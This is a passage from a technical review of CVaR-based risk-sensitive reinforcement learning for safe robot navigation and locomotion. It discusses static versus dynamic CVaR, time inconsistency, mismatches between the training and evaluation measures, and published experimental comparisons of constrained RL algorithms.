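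In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) made the adversary a second learner. Suppose α = 0.1, so the adversary starts with a budget of 10, and the robot has a 2% chance of slipping. The adversary raises this to 10%, a factor of 5. If the robot slips, the adversary's budget falls to 10/5 = 2. If it does not, the budget grows to about 10.9, because the adversary made that outcome less likely. The robot's policy maximizes its mean return under these altered probabilities, while the adversary minimizes it. Godbout and colleagues prove that if neither side can improve further, the policy has the best possible CVaR of return. Ordinary algorithms can train both sides because each only optimizes a mean.

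The test environment was a small grid where the shortest path runs beside lava and one move in ten is random. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the learned paths moved away from the lava. The adversary used most of its budget near the start, where the lava was close. With a larger budget, it also saved some in open areas to use near the goal.

Overall, the paths matched the reference paths about as well as those of a quantile-based method did, and they were closer to the reference path at α = 0.04. But the reference came from a dynamic program by Chow and colleagues, and *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that this program can choose a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how the program evaluates policies. Its step-by-step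 calculation overestimates the CVaR of return for some policies, so a worse policy can look like the best one. They also prove that, in some problems, no single policy of the kind the program searches for is optimal at every risk level. Neither result affects the dual form itself, which *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on.

Standard robust training limits the adversary at each step. An adversary that can double the chance of a slip at each step can make an episode with ten slips 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. If it could make a whole episode at most 10 times as likely, it could double the chance of only three slips. Godbout and colleagues argue that per-step limits are hard to set, because a loose limit makes the policy overcautious and a tight one adds little robustness.

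A developer can also check robustness after training. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* calculates every action a policy might take if its sensor readings were off by a bounded amount, then counts the states in which all of those actions stay within a safety margin. The paper's CVaR-trained policy passed in 99.1% of states. RCPO, which constrains the mean, had a lower average cost but passed in 97.4%. CVaR-CPO, which also trains on tail risk, passed in only 94.1%, while a policy with no safety constraint passed in 98.4%.

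### Scenes outside the set

The adversary behind CVaR can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose a developer trains a robot in 100 flats, each equally often, and each flat always produces its own fixed cost. At α = 0.01, the adversary can put all its weight on the costliest flat, so CVaR equals the maximum cost over the 100 flats. It still can't put any weight on a flat outside the training set.

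The maximum cost over randomly drawn test scenes limits how often a new scene will exceed it, but not by how much. If the developer finishes training and then draws 100 test flats at random, the next flat from the same source is equally likely to take any place when all 101 are ranked by cost. The chance that it exceeds the previous maximum is therefore at most 1/101. For the household robot's 200 object-finding scenes, the figure is about 0.5%. In either case, the excess could be 1 or 1,000.

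The argument fails for the training scenes, because the policy has adapted to them. A large network might memorize where the stove stands in each of the 100 flats, which would bring the maximum down to zero without teaching the robot to recognize a stove. Worst-group training, which minimizes the error on the group of examples where it is highest, carries the same risk. The argument also fails when new scenes come from a different source, such as when a robot trained in computer-generated homes is used in real ones. Robust training can add other layouts or slippery floors to the permitted set, but only if the developer thinks of them.

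## Does the tail measure in training match the one in evaluation?

A policy trained to lower CVaR may be lowering a different quantity from the one its evaluator measures, even when both are called CVaR and the scenes come from the same source. Tetteh and Fleming call the risk quantities in training and evaluation "related but not interchangeable". Their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, differs from their evaluation in several ways.

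| | Penalty that trains the policy | CVaR in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Discounted by 0.99 per step | Undiscounted |
| Counted from | The current state and action | The start of the episode |
| Tail | Worst 25% of predicted outcomes | Worst 10% of episodes |
| Actions | Sampled from the policy | The policy's mean action |
| Scenes | New layouts, with costly steps oversampled for the critic | New layouts |

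### What each difference changes

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start, and a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much. Two policies might each have a mishap in one episode out of ten. The first policy's mishap adds 1 to the cost at each of the first 20 steps, and the second's adds 1 at each of 100 steps, beginning at step 500. At α = 0.1, their undiscounted CVaRs are 20 and 100. Discounting from the start of the episode makes them about 18 and 0.4, which reverses their order. A critic also evaluates later states, so its cost estimate is high when the late mishap is near, but it is very low at the start, when another route might still avoid the mishap.

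Discounting also interacts with risk aversion. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) let an agent choose among six targets on a grid. The targets differed in distance and in how uncertain their payoffs were. They tested three levels of risk aversion with two discount functions, and each combination had a different best target. The example uses a different risk measure, but it shows that a developer can't choose the discount and the risk measure independently.

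The tail fraction α should match in training and evaluation, even when everything else does. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.25 and 50 at α = 0.1. With a budget of 25, it would meet the limit if trained at α = 0.25 but fail if evaluated at α = 0.1. Because costs are never negative, CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 2.5 times CVaR at α = 0.25, so a training limit of 10 at α = 0.25 would be enough to keep CVaR at α = 0.1 within the budget.

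During training, the policy samples its actions, while an evaluator may always use the mean action. Using the mean action can lower the cost if random swerves caused some of the collisions, or raise it if a stuck robot needed a random move to get free. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, a simulated four-legged robot had a return of 2,715 during training, but the finished policy scored −628 with mean actions. Training had continued in between, so the switch to mean actions may not explain the whole drop.

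Small samples can also distort the measure. Tetteh and Fleming tested a multiplier, λ, driven by CVaR at α = 0.1 over the last ten training episodes. A tenth of ten episodes is one episode, so the estimate is the highest of the ten costs. For the 90/10 policy, the estimate is 100 about 65% of the time and 0 otherwise, so λ would fall about a third of the time even though the true CVaR is 100.

The mix of scenes has a similar effect. If the cost is always 100 in cluttered flats and 0 in other flats, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50 when 5% of the flats are cluttered and 100 when 10% are.

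### A plan that changes halfway

The remaining difference, between cost from the current state and cost from the start, takes more explaining. A static risk measure applies once, to the cost of the whole episode. An evaluator who averages the ten costliest of 100 episodes is using static CVaR. A dynamic risk measure applies again at every step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls this the nested approach. Without discounting, and with c₀, c₁ and so on for the costs of successive steps, it is

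CVaR[c₀ + CVaR[c₁ + CVaR[c₂ + …]]],

where each inner CVaR depends on the state reached by then.

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) constructed a small decision tree in which the preferred action changes midway. With its payoffs turned into costs, the tree could describe a robot heading for a hallway. With probability 0.9 the hallway is clear and the episode costs nothing. Otherwise a cart blocks the way, and the robot can either back out, which always costs 20, or squeeze past, which costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1.

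| Plan if blocked | Costs over 1,000 episodes | CVaR (α = 0.1) at the start | CVaR (α = 0.1) at the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back out | 900 at 0, 100 at 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Squeeze past | 900 at 0, 90 at 10, 10 at 40 | 13 | 40 |

At the start, squeezing past is the better plan. If the robot recalculates CVaR when it meets the cart, the new value covers only the worst tenth of what can happen from there, and backing out looks better. The robot then abandons its plan, and the evaluator measures 20 instead of 13. Researchers call this reversal "time inconsistency."

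The robot meets the cart in exactly 10% of episodes, and these make up the whole worst-10% tail. The correct tail fraction at the cart is therefore 1, so the robot should compare mean costs there, 13 against 20. Gagne and Dayan describe static CVaR as adjusting α during the episode, here from 0.1 to 1.

Dynamic CVaR removes the inconsistency differently, by assigning the blocked hallway a value of 20 or 40 and carrying that value back to the start. The robot therefore plans to back out and follows that plan, but the evaluator still measures 20.

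Gagne and Dayan also compared the three approaches on a small grid. The agent could earn 3 by leaving on the right, lose 2 by leaving on the left, or lose 15 by falling off the bottom. Moving right doubled the risk of slipping downward. At α = 0.18, the static agent headed right from every position. The agent that recalculated CVaR in each state set out to the right but turned back if it slipped. The dynamic agent gave up at the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behaved more alike.

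Dynamic CVaR often exaggerates risk because it applies CVaR at every step, taking the worst part of the worst part. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example with two steps and two equally likely outcomes at each. The worst two of the four possible endings have costs of 4 and 2, so static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3. Dynamic CVaR is 4 because it counts only the worse outcome at each step.

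Dynamic CVaR can also understate risk. Suppose a robot faces two successive 6% chances of an accident that costs 100 and ends the episode. The total chance is 11.6%, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. Dynamic CVaR is 60 just before the second chance, which makes it 84 at the start. A limit on dynamic CVaR therefore doesn't guarantee that the evaluator's CVaR meets the same limit.

### The best CVaR at every state

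Recalculating CVaR in each state is common. Dabney and colleagues proposed doing this with their implicit quantile networks, choosing in each state the action whose predicted distribution has the best CVaR. WCSAC and OQ-SAC use the same per-state CVaR in their cost penalties.

Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this rule can miss both the best static policy and the best dynamic one. The hallway example shows the static failure. One of the paper's counterexamples shows the dynamic failure, and it is adapted here with costs instead of payoffs and with specific numbers. Let α = 0.2. A robot can accept a guaranteed cost of 99 or enter a passage where two things can go wrong in turn, each with probability 0.3. It incurs a cost of 100 only if both do, which happens 9% of the time. The passage's whole-episode CVaR is 9/0.2 = 45,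 so a robot following the rule enters it. Because 0.3 exceeds α, dynamic CVaR counts only the bad outcome at each step. The passage's dynamic CVaR is therefore 100, and the best dynamic choice is to accept 99.

Lim and Malik also tested the rule on a three-step task with a risky action and a steadier one. For α above about 0.63, the best fixed policy takes the risky action every time, but the per-state rule switches to the steadier action at the last step whenever α is below about 0.83, because it ignores the reward already collected. In the video game Asterix, the rule produced a lower CVaR of return than training on the mean, although Lim and Malik did only three training runs per method.

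### Keeping track of the cost so far

The remedy for static CVaR is the running tally from Chow and colleagues' method, an approach Bäuerle and Ott set out in 2011. The tally, b, starts at the threshold ν, and each step's cost c is subtracted from it. With discounting, the result is then divided by γ, so the update is b ← (b − c)/γ. An outer search finds the best ν. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the undiscounted form, with rewards in place of costs. The undiscounted form fits an evaluator who totals each episode without discounting.

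In the hallway example, ν = 0 is a suitable threshold. The robot meets the cart with b = 0, so every further unit of cost counts in full. It compares the mean costs, 13 and 20, and squeezes past as planned.

Lim and Malik's simpler algorithm learns one distribution for each state and action, instead of a separate one for every value of b. It picks the first action by CVaR, sets the threshold to that action's VaR, updates the threshold after each step, and picks later actions by their expected shortfall against it. Assuming a unique optimal policy that depends only on the current state, they prove that the right answer is stable under the learning update. Whether learning reaches it from other starting points remains open. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can lead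 to the wrong policy.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) bounds how far the CVaR achieved with the larger state can be from the best possible one. Moghimi and colleagues extended that approach to other discount functions. Their conditions also allow training without discounting when episodes have a known time limit, and matching the evaluation usually requires training that way.

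If the penalty comes only at the end of an episode, most steps give the learner no signal. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead penalize each step by the excess it adds. They proved that their update converges to the correct values from any bounded starting guess, whereas the older update can converge to zero everywhere.

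Training on the correct objective does not always produce a better result. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compared the per-state rule with two methods that track accumulated reward. In a simulated trading task at α = 0.5, the rule reached a CVaR of return of 0.14, against 0.27 and 0.28 for the tracking methods. At α = 0.2 it scored slightly better, at −0.17 against −0.21 and −0.27. In a lunar-lander simulation, the differences at both levels were smaller than the variation between training runs.

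Training on a static CVaR does not guarantee a match either. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) minimizes a static CVaR of discounted cost from one given starting state. For a household robot, the starting state includes the flat, so this CVaR would describe the tail within a single flat.

### One bad scene in ten

Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenes ten times each. Every episode has a cost of 50 in one scene and 0 in the other nine. Pooled CVaR at α = 0.1, taken over all 100 episodes, is 50. CVaR calculated separately for each scene is 50 in one and 0 in nine, so its average is 5, the same as the mean cost.

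The table compares this case with two others that have the same ten costly episodes in different places.

| Episodes that cost 50 | Mean cost | Average of per-scene CVaRs | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten runs of one scene | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Five runs in each of two scenes | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| One run in each of ten scenes | 5 | 50 | 50 |

The average of per-scene CVaRs always lies between the mean and pooled CVaR. It cannot exceed pooled CVaR because pooled CVaR averages the worst tenth of all episodes, while the worst tenths of each scene combine to form a tenth of all episodes that is not necessarily the worst tenth overall.

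Moghimi and Ku use a decomposition theorem by Pflug and Pichler that gives the exact relation. If pᵢ is the share of episodes in scene i, and αᵢ is the fraction of that scene's episodes in the pooled tail, then

pooled CVaR = Σ pᵢ × (αᵢ/α) × (CVaR of scene i at tail fraction αᵢ).

The bad scene has αᵢ = 1 and the others have αᵢ = 0, so the sum is 0.1 × 10 × 50 = 50. As in the cart example, the tail fraction has to change once the robot is in the bad scene, but a per-state penalty keeps it at 0.1.

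A critic that can distinguish the scenes reproduces the per-scene calculation. It predicts a cost of 50 at every quantile in the bad scene and 0 at every quantile in the others, so its CVaR equals its mean in each scene. The penalty λ × CVaR(s, a) is then identical to λ × Q(s, a), the penalty in SAC-Lagrangian. A per-state CVaR penalty is equivalent to a mean-cost penalty for any α when cost varies between scenes the critic can distinguish but not by chance within them.

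To test whether this affects the policy, suppose each of the nine easy scenes has a cost of 4, and training can make one of two changes that reduce reward by the same amount.

| Change | Mean cost | Average of per-scene CVaRs | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.6 | 50 |
| Remove all cost from the easy scenes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Cut the bad scene's cost from 50 to 20 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 20 |

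The per-state penalty favors improving the easy scenes, which leaves pooled CVaR at 50, twice a budget of 25. A pooled objective favors improving the bad scene, which makes the policy tail-safe. SL-SAC's multiplier λ follows the measured CVaR of recent episodes, so it would keep rising while that CVaR stayed at 50. But a larger λ strengthens the penalty in every scene alike.

This may help explain why a mean-cost penalty did as well as a CVaR penalty in one of Tetteh and Fleming's comparisons, but they did not measure how predictable the costs were. A developer could check this by comparing an accurate critic's top quantiles with its mean at the start of many scenes. If they are nearly equal in every scene, the tail penalty adds little beyond a mean penalty.

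A robot with a camera often cannot tell at first which kind of flat it is in. If all ten scenes look the same from the doorway, the critic predicts a 10% chance of a cost of 50, and its CVaR is 50, the same as the pooled value. If the critic can distinguish only cluttered scenes from uncluttered ones, and the bad scene is one of five cluttered ones, its CVaR is 50 in those five and 0 in the others, averaging 25. As the robot looks around and recognizes the flat, the prediction becomes certain and the penalty moves toward the mean cost. A critic that receives the simulator's full state or has memorized the training flats reaches that point immediately.

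Rigter distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and treats both in one model. The state includes the agent's current beliefs about its environment, and the objective is the static CVaR of return from the start. A bad flat therefore counts toward the tail as bad luck does, even after the robot has recognized that the flat is bad.

### What has to agree

To reach the best static CVaR, a policy may need to know its cost so far. The training objective itself matches an evaluator's CVaR only if both use:

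- the same definition of cost, with the same discounting or none;
- the whole episode from its start, with the same time limit;
- a single CVaR of the episode's total cost, without a fresh one at each state or step;
- the same tail fraction α and the same budget d;
- the same way of choosing actions, sampled or mean;
- the same probability for each kind of scene, with episodes from all scenes in one pool.

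## Does training on a tail measure make the worst episodes safer?

Policies trained on a tail measure often have a lower CVaR than the expected-cost policies they are compared with, but the tail measure may not be the cause. CVaR is never below the mean, so penalizing CVaR also penalizes cost in general more heavily. Algorithms that use a tail measure often have better critics or exploration as well. Few experiments control for these differences.

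### Stronger constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming went back to two navigation tasks where standard algorithms had failed. They tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs.

| Family | What it does | PointGoal1 runs | PointButton1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | Uses a reachability critic to penalize predicted violations or to decide where the policy may pursue reward | 13 | 0 |
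| Visible budget | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 4 | 0 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | Adjusts λ by the tail of recent episodes but keeps a critic of mean cost | 8 | 4 |
| Quantile critic | Penalizes each action by its predicted CVaR | 4 | 5 |

Tetteh and Fleming ran full post-training tests on 17 PointGoal1 settings, including an unconstrained reference policy, and none was tail-safe. As each method penalized cost more heavily, return fell toward zero, while CVaR at α = 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far above the budget of 25. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero at every level of tightening, and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

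Hazards in the robot's path could explain the lost return, but not the high CVaR that remained. The hazards in PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that stayed still in a clear spot would have no return and no cost. A policy with almost no return and a CVaR above 130 does worse than staying still, which suggests that training went wrong. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the failures may also be bad luck.

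### OQ-SAC on running robots and in navigation

In a wider test, Tetteh and Fleming compared their quantile-based algorithm, OQ-SAC, with two algorithms that constrain the mean, on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC also explores optimistically, as ORAC does. The locomotion robots earn reward by moving and incur a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, Hopper has one and Ant has four. The table gives averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

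| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 | 0 | 3255 | 597 | 3146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2656 | 0.9 | 2909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1617 | 10.7 | 1273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
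| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, even though it constrains only the mean.

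SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit on mean cost as well as doing badly in the tail, with mean costs of 308 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper. This failure may depend on the setup, because when Keswani and colleagues ran SAC-Lagrangian on the same two tasks with the same limit, its mean costs were about 7 and 19. When a baseline's results vary this much between papers, a single comparison can't show how much the tail measure helps.

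In navigation, no method was tail-safe on any task. OQ-SAC had a higher CVaR than SAC-Lagrangian on three of the four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had better return and CVaR than OQ-SAC on PointGoal2, PointButton1 and CarButton1. With three runs per method, these differences are uncertain, but there is no sign in them that the tail penalty helped.

### Replacing the tail penalty with a mean penalty

The most direct test of the tail measure is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method and keeps the rest. Tetteh and Fleming ran two ablations of OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The first replaced the CVaR penalty with a penalty on mean predicted cost. The second kept the CVaR penalty and removed the exploration shift.

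| Version | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2948 | 0 | 1246 | 0.5 |
| No exploration shift | 2908 | 0 | 1162 | 5.4 |

Every run of every version was tail-safe. All three versions used the same λ on a given task, so switching from CVaR to the mean could only weaken the penalty. The weaker penalty still kept every run tail-safe. The mean-cost version had a higher return on Hopper, but the gap of 369 is smaller than the standard deviations across runs, 398 and 556, so it is not firm evidence that this version performs better. The HalfCheetah returns are not comparable, because the full version trained for half as many steps.

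On these two tasks, OQ-SAC controlled the tail without a tail measure. It also did so without the exploration shift, although Tetteh and Fleming did not remove both at once. Every version kept the groups of critics, the extra sampling of costly steps and a large fixed λ, and any of these may have controlled the tail.

Neither task is a demanding test of the tail measure. Full OQ-SAC's mean costs were 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.1 on Hopper, far below the 2.5 that guarantees tail safety. A robot can avoid nearly all cost by staying under the speed limit, which brings both the mean and the tail close to zero. The choice of measure should matter more where a useful policy has to incur some cost, but Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat the ablation in navigation.

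A comparison with WCSAC suggests that the size of the penalty matters a great deal. Tetteh and Fleming ran the Gaussian version of WCSAC with α = 0.1 and λ fixed at 5, but for OQ-SAC they set λ separately for each locomotion task, between 20 and 30.

| Task | λ for OQ-SAC | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | WCSAC return (λ = 5) | WCSAC CVaR (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2868 | 0 | 2756 | 0 |
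| Ant | 20 | 2656 | 0.9 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1617 | 10.7 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 30 | 877 | 1.0 | 1016 | 179.8 |

On Hopper, a tail penalty with λ = 5 left a CVaR of about 180, while the mean-cost version of OQ-SAC, with λ = 30, had a CVaR of 0.5. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so λ may not explain the whole gap. On Ant, WCSAC's problem was its very low return of −683, which a larger λ would probably not have fixed. Keswani and colleagues got a return of 2,846 on Ant with the quantile version of WCSAC, at a mean cost of 10.6, so the low return seems to reflect the version of WCSAC that produced it and its settings more than tail training in general.

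### When a tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming propose that training can control the tail when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. They checked this by running 200 test episodes with one OQ-SAC policy per task. On HalfCheetah every episode was within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On Walker2d 99.5% of episodes were within budget, and the median return was 2,962. On PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1 some safe episodes earned a high return, but they were too rare for training to control the tail.

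They also suggest that the spread of costs may be a clue. For a SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, costs fell into separate low and high clusters, while on PointButton1 they were more diffuse. In navigation, the costliest episodes built up violations over long stretches, which fits a robot that lingers in hazards better than one that crashes badly once.

Part of this account is true by definition. If ten or more of 100 test episodes exceed the budget, the ten costliest all exceed it, and so does their average. A tail-safe policy must therefore keep at least 91 of 100 episodes within budget. Because tail safety already requires frequent safe episodes, their frequency can't explain why training achieves it on one task and not on another. The condition on return adds information, but Tetteh and Fleming measured it on policies that had already finished training. They call the pattern an association,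 not a necessary or sufficient condition. To show that the return condition can predict success, someone would have to measure it before tail training begins.

They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number and λ held at 0.06.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean return of those episodes | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
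| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

CVaR rose with the number of hazards, except in the run with two. In that run, 94 episodes were within budget, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 for CVaR to reach 116. No setting was tail-safe, so we can't tell from this test at what point the tail becomes controllable. With a single hazard, the policy came fairly close to being tail-safe while keeping a high return, and a larger λ might have brought it within budget.

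Tetteh and Fleming point out that the tail was controlled in all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks. Their data can't separate the effect of how costs are distributed from other differences between the two kinds. They also note that most results rest on three training runs and that each CVaR estimate averages only ten episodes.

McCarthy and colleagues did control a tail in navigation, at a larger α, so hazards on the floor do not by themselves make the tail uncontrollable. They used a modified PointGoal1, with episodes of 400 longer steps and a limit of 10, and trained for five million steps, compared with one million in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments. ORAC trained at α = 0.5 had a CVaR of 8.9 at that α and a return of 34.2, close to SAC-Lagrangian's 35.1. Trained at α = 0.25, it had a CVaR of 10.0 at that α. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 must then be between 10 and 25, or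 up to 2.5 times the limit. That still may not be tail-safe by Tetteh and Fleming's standard, but it is much closer than any high-return policy they tested on the standard PointGoal1.

### What the methods' own papers measured

The papers that introduced the other methods report different quantities under the heading of tail risk.

| Method | Tail result reported | How the authors measured it | Limits for expected-cost baselines |
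|---|---|---|---|
| ORAC | CVaR of episode cost at α = 0.5 and 0.25 | 100 complete episodes per run, after training | The same limit as for ORAC |
| TRC | Gaussian estimate of CVaR at α = 0.125 | Final policies in simulation, and ten episodes per method on a real robot | Three limits, with the best result reported |
| Canary, CVaR-CPO, CPPO | Share of episodes over the limit | Average over the second half of training | No expected-cost baseline |
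| BCPPO | CVaR of cost per step | Evaluation runs with shared seeds | The same limit as for BCPPO |
| SL-SAC | None, only mean episode cost | 30 episodes after training | The same limit as for SL-SAC |

Only Kim and Oh tried their expected-cost baselines at more than one limit. They reported the best value, but their main performance score divides an episode's reward by one plus its number of violations, so it mixes task success with safety. They also estimated CVaR with the Gaussian formula instead of averaging the worst episodes, so their figures may be too low. For the simulated point robot, the estimated CVaR was 0.017 violations per step for TRC and 0.058 for CPO, against a limit of 0.025.

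Kim and Oh's test with a real wheeled robot gives simpler evidence. TRC hit an obstacle in none of its ten episodes, and CPO in four of ten. If the two had the same true failure rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. WCSAC also had no collisions, but its total reward was slightly negative. CPO, the expected-cost baseline, did not control the mean either. Its average violation rate on the real robot was 0.276, more than ten times the loosest limit used in training.

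Tangri and Calliess measured how often the cost exceeded the limit, not how far over it went. They aimed to keep this to at most 2% of episodes and trained each method 30 times. On their version of PointGoal, Canary exceeded the limit in 1.1% of episodes, CVaR-CPO in 1.5% and CPPO, a CVaR-constrained form of PPO, in 4.5%. Their returns were 4.0, 6.4 and 7.3, compared with 69.0 for unconstrained PPO. On a task with a four-legged robot and a limited battery, CVaR-CPO exceeded the limit in 3.8% of episodes. A policy that meets a CVaR limit at α = 0.02 can exceed that limit in at most 2% of episodes, so CVaR-CPO did not consistently meet its constraint on that task.

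In those tests, Tangri and Calliess had the CPO baseline constrain the probability of exceeding the limit rather than the expected cost, so all the constrained methods in their comparison target the tail in some form. Their results can help a developer choose among tail methods, but can't show whether tail training beats training on the mean.

Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with three expected-cost methods, but they replaced the tasks' built-in safety costs with an artificial one. It penalizes effort slightly and adds a spike when the vector of the robot's sensor readings exceeds a set length. No other method beat BCPPO on both return and CVaR, but this is weak evidence because the same is true of any method with the highest return, whatever its CVaR. The pushing task provides stronger evidence, since BCPPO matched or beat every other method there on both measures.

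### Lower tails with even lower means

The clearest measurements in these papers come from McCarthy and colleagues, who did ten training runs per method. The table gives their results for the modified PointGoal1, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (α = 0.5) | CVaR (α = 0.25) | CVaR (α = 0.25) / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 2.0 |
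| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| ORAC, trained at α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| ORAC, trained at α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The worst episodes clearly became safer. At α = 0.25, CVaR fell from 31 to between 10 and 12.4, while return fell by at most 3 points. But mean cost fell by a larger factor, so the remaining cost was more concentrated in the worst episodes than before. On PointButton1, the ratio of CVaR to mean cost also rose, from 1.8 to between 2.4 and 2.7. In Kim and Oh's simulations, TRC had a lower mean violation rate and a lower estimated CVaR than CPO, and the mean violation rate was again lower by the larger factor.

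If tail training worked mainly by removing the worst episodes, CVaR would probably fall faster than the mean. These results look more like the effect of a stricter limit on cost in general. They don't settle the question, because costs often become more concentrated as they become rarer, whatever the training objective. The missing comparison is SAC-Lagrangian held to a mean cost of about 5. McCarthy and colleagues gave it the same limit of 10 as the other methods, but its mean cost was 15.5.

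Exploration made little difference in this task. ORAC and WCSAC had nearly the same costs when trained at the same α, and ORAC's return was less than 1 point higher.

Keswani and colleagues tested the effect of the tail fraction alone by training SL-SAC with α set to 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where α = 1 is ordinary expected-cost training. As α fell, the average cost during training also fell, and returns stayed competitive. At α = 1, cost often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. A smaller α thus acted as a stricter limit on the mean. They did not report tail costs, so the experiment can't show whether the worst episodes improved more than the rest.

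McCarthy and colleagues also ran tests in a building-energy simulator with random power cuts. The agent cannot prevent a power cut, but it can store energy in advance. The cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from its target over a month, with a limit of 720 and α = 0.05. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 773 and a CVaR of 861, compared with 623 and 700 for WCSAC. The lower mean accounts for about 150 of the roughly 160-point drop in CVaR. During power cuts, SAC-Lagrangian left the comfort range in 73% of time steps and WCSAC in 70%. WCSAC had learned to keep costs lower in general but was not much better at handling power cuts. ORAC had about the same CVaR as WCSAC but left the range in only 65% of those steps, perhaps because its exploration found better ways to prepare.

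### A choice that the mean gets wrong

In McCarthy and colleagues' version of the Guarded Maze, no limit on mean cost could replace the tail measure. With a guard present in 10% of episodes, the short route has a lower mean cost than the long one, 3.8 against 4, and earns more reward. An agent that minimizes mean cost, maximizes reward or combines the two with any multiplier λ will therefore prefer the short route. A mean limit between 3.8 and 4 allows the short route but rules out always taking the long one, and a lower limit rules out always taking either. CVaR favors the long route because the short route's tail consists entirely of episodes with the guard.

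The training results agree with this calculation. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten runs, while WCSAC sometimes found the long route and ORAC usually did. The tail measure made the long route the best choice, and better exploration helped the agent find it. When the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short route's mean cost rises to 4.7. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten of those runs too, but its mean limit was 5, which the short route still met. A mean limit of 4 would favor the long route, as the tail measure does.

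The tail measure itself therefore has a demonstrated benefit when a policy must choose between a small, certain harm and a rare, severe one, and choosing by the average would lead it to the wrong one. On the speed-limited robots, one cautious behavior lowers both the mean and the tail, and a strong enough penalty on either can produce it. A household robot could face both situations. Driving more slowly past furniture would reduce nearly every kind of collision, while a detour around a room where a child sometimes plays might add a few scrapes to every episode. The experiments with these methods used short lists of sensor readings, not camera images. They do not show how often a robot that sees through a camera would face a choice like the detour, or whether it would recognize the danger in time.

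## Is it unfair to judge a policy trained on expected cost by its worst episodes?

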